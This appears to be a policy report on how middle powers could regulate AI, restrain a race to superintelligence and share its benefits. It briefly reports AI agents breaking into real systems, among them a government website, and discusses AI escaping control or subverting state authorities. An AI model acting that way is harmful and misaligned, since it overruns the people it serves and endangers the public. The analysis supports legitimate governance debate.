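| Binding documents that do so | 5 of 20 |
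| Jurisdictions with a binding duty on developers to have models evaluated | the EU only |

Governments largely address the same AI topics but seldom impose binding requirements. Japan and Kenya have general AI provisions in all four areas but no binding law in any of them. South Africa has nothing in any area. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that make model developers assess risks. Elsewhere, duties tend to fall on organizations that a regulator already supervised. An Australian rule, for example, binds suppliers of internet services, and a Brazilian one binds courts that use AI.

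The timing is also poor for safety. Fewer than a third of the provisions on risk assessment apply before a model's release, and fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority. Bans target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so a regulator usually has to wait for someone to misuse a system before acting.

The study borrowed many of its categories from the EU's Act, which makes the EU look more complete than it might under another scheme. It also covers official texts but not companies' voluntary commitments. It found that none of the risk assessments assigned to public authorities takes place specifically before release, although Britain's institute has tested models before release for years. Leaving out voluntary commitments is fair in a study of law, but it means the study can't show whether expertise or regulation does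 more for safety.

### Leicht's criticism

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates have overestimated what middle powers can do about American models. Foreign rules, on this account, work best when few people notice them. Officials could once settle technical standards quietly, and companies adapted before politicians took an interest. AI is now too prominent for that. If a European rule became a real burden on an American developer, the company could ask the US government to fight it.

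He concedes that the Act's provisions on general-purpose models are better than the rest of it and that the code implements them well. But he doubts that they add enough to California's law to justify the effort. He expects even less from a UN agreement on "red lines" for AI, because no American government would let other countries dictate what it does. He thinks it would be impossible to win support for coercive measures to halt superintelligence.

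He also thinks the strategy does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports. In Europe, advocates who ask a government to use its influence with Washington for the good of the world seem not to care about the national interest. Ministers then stop listening to them on matters where they could help.

Leicht wants those advocates to work on protecting their own countries. Criminals with AI may attack rich middle powers early, since these have money to steal and governments that are slow to prepare. A government that can't regulate the models these criminals use can still pay for better defences, and European rearmament has made money available for that. He is also worried about incomes, because a middle power can't easily tax an American laboratory whose AI replaces its workers. If such a country grows by 2% a year and the leader by 5%, the ratio of the leader's economy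 to its own rises by about a third in ten years. If the leader grows by 12%, the ratio rises to about two and a half times its starting value.

RUSI similarly argues, on economic grounds, that people will accept AI in shipyards and hospitals only if those who introduce it put safety first (Wired-Gov).

Britain has begun to do some of what Leicht recommends. Two pilot schemes used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. A monitoring service has helped cut the time to repair a known weakness from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The need for this work was clear on 22 October 2026, when governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language much of the web runs on.

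But this work still leaves a country dependent on American developers. The best tool for finding flaws is a frontier model, so Britain needs access to these models for its defences as well as its tests. Faster repairs also offer little protection if a company loses control of a system that can improve itself, the danger the institute's directors described in November. Leicht could reply that middle powers can't prevent that anyway, and whether they can is the central disagreement.

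### Shared evidence, diplomacy and readiness for a crisis

Leicht's argument is more convincing about regulation than about testing. Testing helps a company by alerting it to a jailbreak before its customers find out, and it doesn't require American voters to accept a European law. The International AI Safety Report is equally hard to resent. This kind of help uses up little of the helper's political credit, although the White House's request in September showed that Washington may still want to control it. It also leads only to changes that developers are willing to make.

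Diplomacy has produced few commitments despite many meetings. A UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 ended with a proposal to link existing initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) judges that this can't offset American and Chinese dominance, but could help other countries agree on basic safety standards and strengthen their collective position. Norway and Finland led the joint statement on frontier models that 20 countries and the EU issued that autumn. In October, Chatham House described the statement as just a call to action, but also as a possible sign that middle powers are building the networks they need. Britain didn't sign it, though it wants to lead. In a speech in London that month, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI.

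Burnham's own plan is a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. It would commit governments to human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and use of the technology for public benefit, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He has asked the institute to publish draft standards and offered its help to other countries. But when he proposed a single set of global principles in September, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme" (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Leicht's prediction about American sovereignty has held up well so far. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of both the United States and China.

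In a March report, Chatham House (2026) argues that governments have failed to coordinate on AI because its politics and economics make coordination nearly impossible, and that they should prepare now to act together after a crisis. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Chatham House expects this to work only where governments can build on existing institutions. Leicht isn't persuaded by a version of this argument made for the UN red lines, arguing that a text Washington ignores today won't bind it later.

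The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. After OpenAI's agents broke into real systems, including an Australian government website, Britain gave its institute more money and 20 countries signed a statement. The United States still didn't accept outside control. But no country lost power or banking services, so a worse crisis might change more minds.

Preparing for a crisis also requires less American consent than a treaty does. Middle powers could agree on what counts as a serious incident, who must report it and whose experts would examine the model. The study of twenty jurisdictions suggests that little of this exists, since incidents mostly have to be reported through channels made for other purposes. Britain is considering whether to require reports of serious incidents and near misses, but Polo warns that the duty might fall only on the operators of essential services that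 an AI system attacks. If an escaped AI agent attacked a water company, the company would then have to report it, but the agent's developer, who probably knew first, would not.

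## A proposed middle-power agreement to prevent superintelligence

Britain's institute can test a frontier model and the European Commission can order one off the EU market, but neither can stop an American or Chinese company from building superintelligence. Two AI safety organisations, ControlAI and Conjecture, have designed an agreement for middle powers to try to prevent this. Members would restrict AI development at home, cut off AI trade with non-members, and in extreme cases claim a right to attack. Governments would consider such a drastic plan only if the alternatives looked dreadful, as they do in an earlier forecast.

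### Three ways a race could end

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a December 2025 paper by Alex Amadori of ControlAI and his co-authors, considers what the superpowers would do if no agreement restrained them. It argues that once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, a state's strength in every field that matters will depend on how good its best AI is at improving AI. Each superpower would therefore try to reach superintelligence first.

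They expect such a race to end in one of three ways. One superpower could win and dominate the world permanently. A superpower that saw it was losing could attack the leader's AI programme and start a major war. Or someone could lose control of a powerful system, leading to human extinction or something nearly as bad.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of a preventive attack will keep every superpower from racing. But in a later post, *The Three Filters*, Amadori expects a superpower that is about to lose the race to go well beyond sabotaging data centres. It might attack the leading country's power grid, back a coup or invade, and he sees nothing that would reliably stop the fighting from escalating to nuclear war.

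In the forecast, middle powers have little influence over any of this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat would be hard to believe because nobody could say exactly when a research programme had gone far enough to trigger it, and a nuclear power would have no smaller punishment to try first.

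### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power's remaining option is to ally itself with one superpower and hope that this superpower wins and then respects the middle power's sovereignty. Amadori et al. call this the "Vassal's Wager". Chatham House describes a milder version, in which a state commits fully to one superpower's AI ecosystem in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs.

For the wager to succeed, the patron has to win the race to advanced AI, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and leave its ally alone afterwards. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met, given that the ones before it were met, the wager would succeed 24% of the time. These percentages are invented to illustrate how four events can each be fairly likely but unlikely to all happen.

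Staying neutral wouldn't necessarily be better, though. A war between the superpowers or an AI that nobody controls would harm neutral Switzerland as well as America's ally Japan. A country that turns down the wager on its own still faces both dangers and loses its patron's protection. For one government acting alone, the wager may be the best choice. It looks bad only when compared with an option that makes the race less likely, which middle powers could create only by acting together. Forethought's plan is meant to improve the last of the four odds by getting America to bind itself before it wins.

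### What the forecast assumes

The forecast assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development, so it isn't a prediction that Washington and Beijing will fail to reach one.

Given that condition, the conclusion depends mostly on a lead in AI research turning into overwhelming military power. A state still needs factories to turn software into weapons, and time to test them. If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons could survive an attack planned by a superintelligence, the winner couldn't dominate a nuclear-armed rival. The loser would also have less reason to start a war, though the danger of losing control of AI would remain.

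The forecast also depends on leaders coming to believe, before it is too late, that superintelligence is close and would be decisive. A government that is losing the race will risk a war only if it believes this, and there is little sign so far that Xi or Trump does. If governments stayed sceptical, companies could still build a dangerous system, but the forecast race between states might never start.

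Several countries might also stay roughly level. Amadori thinks this is unlikely because advantages in AI compound, so one country would eventually get far enough ahead to win. That follows if AI speeds up AI research as much as he expects, but so far followers have picked up the leaders' discoveries within months.

The forecast also covers a scenario in which progress stalls before AI can automate its own research. Weaker AI might still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate power by causing mass unemployment, and flood democracies with propaganda tailored to each voter. Middle powers would lose influence as foreign companies automated their economies. An agreement against superintelligence would do little about most of these problems.

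### How the agreement would work

Members would start by accepting limits on their own AI development. ControlAI and Conjecture suggest borrowing these from another text, such as Articles IV to IX of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The MIRI draft caps the computing operations a developer may use to train a model. Inspectors would enforce the cap by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. Today's safe applications would stay available. The draft also bans some research. Under Article IX, each member would set up an agency to tell scientists in neighbouring fields what the treaty forbids and to punish those who do it anyway.

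MIRI designed its draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. ControlAI and Conjecture want a coalition that can begin without either country, so they add ways to pressure countries outside it.

Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bars members from trading certain chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies urged the Senate to ratify that convention in 1997, partly because they didn't want to lose foreign customers.

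The penalties would increase if a non-member's research became more dangerous. Members would agree in advance on a series of limits and a response to each. The first limit might be a training run above a certain size, and the last might be handing AI research over to AI. The responses would begin with stronger export controls, followed by sanctions on particular people and companies, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. A superpower would therefore know beforehand which penalty each step would bring. All members would impose the penalty together, so that any retaliation would be spread among them.

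The agreement would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so members could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

None of this would apply until the members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. A government could sign before then without having to punish anyone. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow. ControlAI and Conjecture hope that one superpower would eventually see that it could badly weaken the other by joining, and that both would join for fear of being the last one outside. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that self-interest can favour a moratorium, though their model has no third countries to apply pressure.

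### Who could bring it into force

The table tests the six most obvious candidates, using rounded 2025 estimates of GDP at market exchange rates from the International Monetary Fund and of population from the United Nations. World GDP was about $117tn and world population about 8.23bn.

| Member | GDP | Share of world GDP | Population | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $21.1tn | 18.0% | 450m | 5.5% |
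| Japan | $4.3tn | 3.7% | 123m | 1.5% |
| United Kingdom | $4.0tn | 3.4% | 70m | 0.9% |
| Canada | $2.3tn | 2.0% | 40m | 0.5% |
| South Korea | $1.9tn | 1.6% | 52m | 0.6% |
| Australia | $1.8tn | 1.5% | 27m | 0.3% |
| All six | $35.4tn | 30% | 762m | 9% |
| Needed | $23.4tn | 20% | 1,646m | 20% |

None of the six meets the GDP or population threshold alone. Together they easily meet the GDP threshold, and the EU and Britain would meet it as a pair. But the six have less than half the population they need, a shortfall of about 884 million people.

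India has 1.46 billion people and could close that gap by itself. The EU and India alone would meet both thresholds, with about 22% of world GDP and 23% of world population. Without India, the six would need at least four more countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, which together have about 990 million people.

The thresholds are a poor measure of power over AI. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea hold most of the chokepoints in chipmaking outside Taiwan and the United States, so these four could probably slow American AI more than a much larger group that excluded them. But they have only about 11% of world GDP and 3% of world population, so they would have to wait for India or several other populous countries to join before they could act under the agreement. The wait might be worth it for legitimacy, since a rule backed by a fifth of humanity is harder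 to dismiss as rich countries protecting themselves.

Middle powers could also take a very long time to reach an agreement. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* describes middle powers as states that pursue their own interests and share no ideology or geopolitical agenda. Brazil and Nigeria may care more about getting advanced AI than about stopping it.

### Dependence on the United States

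The United States, which has the most advanced AI and protects most of the six, would probably be the first superpower to face penalties. It stations troops in Germany, Japan and South Korea, and Britain's nuclear submarines carry American missiles. Brookings warns that relying on foreign AI could also limit a state's choices in defence and industry, even if the state remains formally sovereign.

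The agreement would make members give up some AI themselves. If the import restrictions amounted to a ban, a hospital in Toronto would lose access to Claude and ChatGPT as soon as the restrictions took effect, and would not regain it until the United States joined. Members could still use each other's models, such as Mistral's, if those models stayed within the treaty's limits.

Later penalties would hurt some members much more than others. Canada sends roughly 70% of its goods exports to the United States, while Australia sends about a third of its exports to China. If Washington crossed the final limit, isolating the United States economically would devastate Canada but be bearable for Australia. If Beijing crossed it, Australia would suffer more. Even if members acted together, Washington could retaliate against some more than others. As with Leicht's joint laboratory, it could put pressure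 on countries one at a time, even before enough had signed.

When a reader raised this problem, Amadori agreed that the first version of the proposal hadn't dealt with it. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, and added that the plan needs governments deeply convinced of the danger, because a leader who thinks even the best outcome of superintelligence is the end of their own state would be hard to buy off. He is probably right, but few leaders have said they believe this. Heavy exit penalties, like Leicht's no-refund rule, could also keep less convinced governments from signing.

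Leicht credits ControlAI and Conjecture with being honest about what it would take to stop superintelligence from outside, but thinks their answer proves it can't be done. He objects that the plan has no off-ramps and richly rewards any member that defects. He also thinks Americans would rightly be offended by foreigners trying to regulate their economy without American voters' consent.

Yet he can imagine middle powers trying something similar out of desperation. If AI wrecked their economies, countries in the chip supply chain might try to halt AI development, even though he thinks that would be economically suicidal. Such a coalition would form late, but ControlAI and Conjecture expect economic pressure to work best early.

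### Whether a strike would be legal

The UN Charter forbids the use of force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China can each veto authorisation, so the coalition would have to rely on self-defence.

Some governments and lawyers think a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. The usual test, which comes from a dispute over Britain's destruction of the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, requires an overwhelming need to act at once, with no other choice and no time to deliberate. A training run that might produce a dangerous system in six months would almost certainly fail that test. The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel called it self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously.

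Members could agree to treat AI research as an armed attack, but a treaty doesn't bind countries that haven't joined it, and the UN Charter overrides treaties that conflict with it. The clause therefore couldn't make it lawful to bomb a data centre in Texas. Its more immediate use would be as a warning, but it might also shift opinion over time, because the law of self-defence develops partly through what states claim and what other states accept.

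### Finding hidden research

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments' willingness to sign an AI agreement can depend on whether they can verify it. A very large training run is hard to hide. If one advanced chip performs about 2.5 × 10²² useful operations a year, a run of 10²⁷ operations in one year needs 40,000 chips and nearly 80 megawatts. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 400 chips and less than one megawatt, so a company could house it in an ordinary warehouse.

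Inspectors would have to count chips as they left the factory, which is feasible because so few factories make them. Chips that companies have already bought would be harder to find. The limit on computing power would also have to fall over time. If researchers learn to get the same result with a tenth of the computing, a developer can do with one warehouse of chips what used to take ten.

This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. But researchers can develop better algorithms without a special building, and *Article IX* relies on each government to police its own scientists. That works against a scientist who breaks the rules, but not when the government itself is cheating.

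AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, considers how much of arms-control practice could carry over to AI. It finds better prospects for lighter measures, such as reporting duties and thresholds that trigger obligations for developers who cross them, than for intrusive inspection. The coalition would need far more evidence than reports provide before it imposed an embargo, let alone launched a strike. It would also be watching countries that had never agreed to let inspectors in, so it would depend on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. A mistaken report could start a war over a data centre doing harmless work, such as weather modelling.

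### From embargo to war, or to the bomb

The agreement improves on the nuclear threats that the forecast dismisses, because it gives members many smaller steps to take before using force. But ControlAI and Conjecture accept that a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may put up with even complete isolation for a chance at total victory. The members would then have to back down or attack, so the agreement could cause the war it is meant to prevent. By Amadori's own reasoning, a war with a superpower over AI could easily turn nuclear.

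His answer is to start early enough that the harsher measures are rarely needed, though he would be surprised if none were. If they became necessary, he thinks sanctions might at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared a more credible military deterrent.

Some states might seek that deterrent instead of joining the coalition. One reader of the forecast argued that middle powers will feel strong pressure to acquire weapons of mass destruction, perhaps with "fail-deadly" systems that strike back automatically if someone destroys the country's leadership. Such weapons are probably cheaper than a frontier AI programme, and a country can build them without trusting anyone. The reader thought this most likely if governments feared losing their sovereignty more than human extinction, because joining a coalition with security commitments also requires giving up some sovereignty.

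That seems a realistic worry for South Korea or Japan, which have the industry to build a bomb and rely on American protection. Forethought recommends that middle powers maintain the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, for bargaining power. But a country without nuclear weapons would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build them, and might be attacked before it finished. A bomb also offers no protection against an AI that has escaped everyone's control.

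### The landmine treaty

Middle powers have written an arms treaty without the superpowers before. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, frustrated with slow talks at the UN, invited other governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. That December, 122 states signed it. The treaty took effect in March 1999, once 40 had ratified it.

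The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, but legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, members destroyed tens of millions of them, and the United States has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition of smaller states thus changed the behaviour of at least one superpower that it could not punish.

The comparison with the landmine ban fails mainly because that ban does good even when some countries ignore it, since each country that stops laying mines leaves fewer for people to step on. A ban on superintelligence achieves almost nothing if a single country builds one. Mines were also an old, cheap weapon that most armies could do without, while a government that believes in superintelligence will see it as the most valuable weapon ever made. And campaigners could show ministers the people mines had maimed, whereas superintelligence has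 no victims yet. MIRI's draft makes a related point about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits a threat that already exists, while an AI agreement has to prevent one from arising.

The treaty's later history is also discouraging. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left after Russia, which had never signed, invaded Ukraine and mined it heavily. They left because they felt threatened by Russia, not because they objected to the treaty's purpose.

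Even this unusually fast treaty took 29 months from Axworthy's invitation to entry into force. A superintelligence treaty that began in December 2026 and moved as quickly would take effect in May 2029, well after the AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake human AI researchers.

Talks on weapons that use AI have moved at a more typical pace. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum cosponsored by six governments were still calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

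### Official support

No government is known to have endorsed the ControlAI and Conjecture agreement. Legislators have gone further than ministers, mostly by supporting national bans combined with a treaty.

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such a system. This definition avoids arguments about intelligence because it is based on what an AI can do to the state, but a regulator might not know that a model met it until the damage had begun.

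More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading was set for 13 November.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced matching bills in the US Congress that would ban superintelligence and pause work on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal safety system was running. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison (Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). By the earlier estimate for Mistral Large 4, that limit would cover Europe's best model as well as America's. The British and American bills would both oblige their governments to seek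 a worldwide treaty. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* judged in September that neither was likely to pass. The Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, which makes a hearing more likely, but Trump could veto the bill.

ControlAI now also promotes a version that the United States would help lead. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that America and its allies should prevent and deter superintelligence anywhere in the world, beginning with bilateral agreements. Allies would then not have to threaten the country that defends them, which is the hardest part of the original plan. But this version depends on persuading the US government, and Trump still rejects any global regulation of AI.

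Heads of government have supported much weaker measures. At a summit in Barbados in November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, and said the aim was not to stop innovation. President Macron told the same summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in members' markets (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Like the proposed agreement, his idea would use market access as leverage, but a company could meet his condition and keep trying to build superintelligence.

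## Proposals for sharing the benefits of AGI

If no agreement stops AGI and the companies that build it keep control of it, they could earn much of the income that now goes to workers and firms in other countries. Benefit-sharing arrangements give countries that don't build advanced AI a share of its use, income or ownership. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes these deliberate arrangements from the gains that reach other countries through ordinary trade. A middle power has to judge how much it will gain from trade before it bargains for more.

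### What to share, and what would be fair

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists three things countries could share: the resources for building AI, the use of finished systems, and the money those systems earn. It also supports giving poorer countries a say in how AI develops. The table separates ownership from income because shareholders, unlike aid recipients, have a legal claim on future profits.

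| Benefit | Example | What the recipient still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models | Cheap accounts for hospitals | The supplier, which can withdraw them |
| Compute | Credits on a shared cloud | Skilled staff, data and electricity |
| Income | Yearly payments from AI profits | The payer's willingness to continue |
| Ownership | Shares in AI companies | The courts where the company is based |
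| A vote | A say in what AI systems refuse to do | Whether the builder obeys the result |

People disagree about how to divide the benefits fairly. A fund that paid every country the same would give Iceland as much as India, while one that paid every person the same would give India more than 3,000 times as much. A fund based on need would go mainly to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, and Canada and Germany would get nothing. Germany would do better if the fund rewarded contributions to AI, since a German company makes the optics for every leading chipmaking machine.

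Some people think AI companies owe the world compensation for the risk they create. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, object to a few companies keeping extreme profits partly because all of humanity will have borne the risk of developing advanced AI. But nobody could pay for that risk in full. If a project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, and each life were valued at $1m, the compensation would be $8.2tn. Money also couldn't help people after they had died, so this principle is a better argument for giving other countries a vote on safety than for sending them money.

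### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a company's binding promise to give away part of any future profits so large that only a breakthrough in AI could produce them. In a report of the same name, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) illustrate it with bands like those of an income tax, based on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year).

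| Profit as a share of world product | Portion of profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Their example is a company that earns $5tn in 2060, when the world produces $268tn (both in 2010 dollars). It pays nothing on the first $268bn, 1% on the next $2,412bn and 20% on the remaining $2,320bn:

0.01 × 2,412 + 0.20 × 2,320 = 24.12 + 464 = $488.12bn.

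That is just under 10% of its profit. Shared equally among ten billion people, the money would come to $49 each, or about $2bn for a country of Canada's present size. Shared among 700 million of the poorest people, it would come to about $700 each, which would change many lives. The clause could therefore do a lot to reduce poverty but very little to help a middle power whose economy AI had disrupted.

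No AI developer is close to paying such sums. World output is now about $117tn, so a company would owe nothing until its profits passed $117bn, and the 20% rate would start at $1.17tn. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65bn a year in mid-2026, so it would be below the first threshold even if it had no costs. A company with $150bn in pre-tax profit, roughly what the most profitable technology companies now earn, would owe $330m.

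Promising to share profits that a company is unlikely to earn costs it little in expectation. O'Keefe and colleagues calculated that a company which in 2019 gave itself a 1% chance of earning $5tn a year by 2060 could value its obligation at about $650m. At exactly the 10% discount rate they mention, the figure is nearer $1.1bn. American courts judge a corporate donation by what directors could expect when they approved it, so the low expected cost also helps make the clause legal.

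But the cost of the promise rises quickly as AGI gets closer. If a company gave itself a 20% chance of owing the same $488bn a year, starting in ten years, the promise would cost it over $400bn today. Its directors would have far more trouble defending that to shareholders, so the best time to ask companies to sign may already have passed.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a mathematical model of the race to powerful AI and finds that companies often gain by joining a windfall clause, and join more often when competition is more dangerous. Companies in the model rarely want to leave, even after learning how capable their rivals are. That is encouraging, but a company that has learned it is ahead is much less tempted to leave than one that has already won and owes hundreds of billions.

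OpenAI's record shows how a company can weaken a commitment to share extreme profits. It once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, well before any windfall, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and left the non-profit with about 26% of the company. That stake is still valuable, but investors no longer have to give up returns above the cap.

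The clause also leaves open who would spend the money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* warns that executives could go from controlling a few percent of profits to perhaps half, which they could spend on their political causes. This would give them even more reason to win the race. An independent fund would avoid most of this problem. O'Keefe and colleagues want accountable trustees, but also suggest letting companies influence the spending so that they agree to sign.

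Governments could tax the profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. However, the United States would collect most of that tax and spend most of it on Americans. A company could voluntarily promise to share its profits with people in other countries without an act of Congress. But it could keep that promise and still pay little, because a company that spends all its revenue on new data centres reports little profit. Basing payments on the company's market value would make them harder to avoid, though the company might then owe money in a year when it had made no profit.

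### The motives for sharing

In a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, Dennis and colleagues examine why anyone would share the benefits of AGI. They find three broad motives that lead to different demands.

A development agency wants AI to raise incomes, so it may be content with cheap access to an American model. A government that wants technological independence would rather have chips and trained engineers, even if its own models are worse. An American official may want customers, allies and support for safety rules, and may require recipients to use American cloud services in return. Only the official's motive gives a leading state a selfish reason to pay, but it also gives that state a reason to attach conditions that undermine the recipient's independence.

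Dennis and colleagues suggest a bargain like Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Countries would get AI if they followed common safety standards. The study also describes how such a bargain could become coercive. A leading state could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restriction in return for something else. The United States could now do this with its chip-licence rule of November 2026.

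Very little money had been offered before the study appeared in early 2025. An American-led partnership had pledged $100m to expand access to AI in developing countries, or about 14 cents for each person in extreme poverty. The US Export-Import Bank had financed less than $8m of AI purchases in nearly four years. The record on foreign aid gives little reason to expect more, since only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

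Some kinds of sharing would also achieve little on their own. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, so a free model would not have reached most people there. A university with donated chips still needs engineers to use them, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with internet access and narrow tools for health, farming and education. This is sensible development policy, but it would do little for South Korea or France, which already have good networks and want a share of the most advanced AI.

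### Forethought's international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes making other countries part-owners of the project that builds AGI. Unlike a joint laboratory of American allies, the project would include the United States. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI. Its author calls the plan a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

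The table shows who would own the project. The last column divides a profit of $1tn by current populations.

| Owner | Share | How it gets the share | Profit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion | about $1,500 |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion | about $360 |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Receive it for keeping the rules | about $12 |
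| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Buy it in stages | depends on the buyers |

Most of this is a return on investment, so the plan mainly rewards contribution. The plan divides half of the free 10% equally among countries and the other half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, each would get $259m plus about $6 per person. India would receive roughly $9bn, or just over $6 per person, while Tuvalu, with 10,000 people, would receive about $26,000 per person.

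Shares determine votes, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what rules the AI must follow and when to deploy it. With nine founders, any four besides the United States could block such a decision.

The draft treaty that accompanies the plan leaves out the requirement for the founders' consent and requires only two-thirds of the votes, which could remove the middle powers' veto. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the free shares also carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 67 percentage points, or 78% of the votes, which is enough to decide everything on its own.

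As physical safeguards, the plan would also put half the computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding state kill switches for the project's data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. One established method hides the key in a curve that can be reconstructed from any six points but not from five, and gives each founder one point. This protects a stored copy, but a model has to be unlocked to run, and an American data centre running it would be the obvious place to steal it.

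France, India and even China could buy in later. Countries that stayed out would be in good standing if they didn't attack members or train models with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. They could then buy access to models the project had opened to them, trade in AI products and receive their part of the free shares. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. Most middle powers would give up little at first, since by the earlier estimate even Mistral Large 4 took about a twentieth of the 10²⁷ limit to train.

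### How much would spread through trade

A government might reasonably skip these proposals if its people will get most of the gains anyway. Forethought hopes for this outcome in its plan for middle powers, which relies on cheap AI and on the factories, skilled workers and suppliers outside the United States. Forethought adds that companies that invent widely useful technologies often keep only a small part of the value.

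Suppose AI companies keep a fraction *k* of the value that AI creates, and the rest goes to whoever owns these other resources. If a fraction *f* of the resources is outside the United States, and all the AI companies are American, other countries receive (1 − *k*)*f* of the value. The United States produces about 26% of world GDP, so a rough estimate of *f* is 74%.

| Part that AI companies keep | Part that goes to other countries |
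|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 90% | 7% |

Historical evidence favours the top row of the table. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations had created since 1948, and that buyers got most of the rest through lower prices. The AI market also looked competitive in 2026.

Prices have fallen for poorer users too. In early 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, a million tokens of input and a million of output from Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $18, or about 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. The same amount from Mistral Large 4, a much newer model, costs $2.80, or less than 3%. The price of finished work has fallen less, because newer models often use more tokens for each task.

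But the argument fails if other countries can't buy the models. During the June ban on Claude Fable, a German factory that depended on the model gained nothing from its low price or from having skilled workers. The factory could switch to another model then, but it might not be able to if the US government restricted every leading developer.

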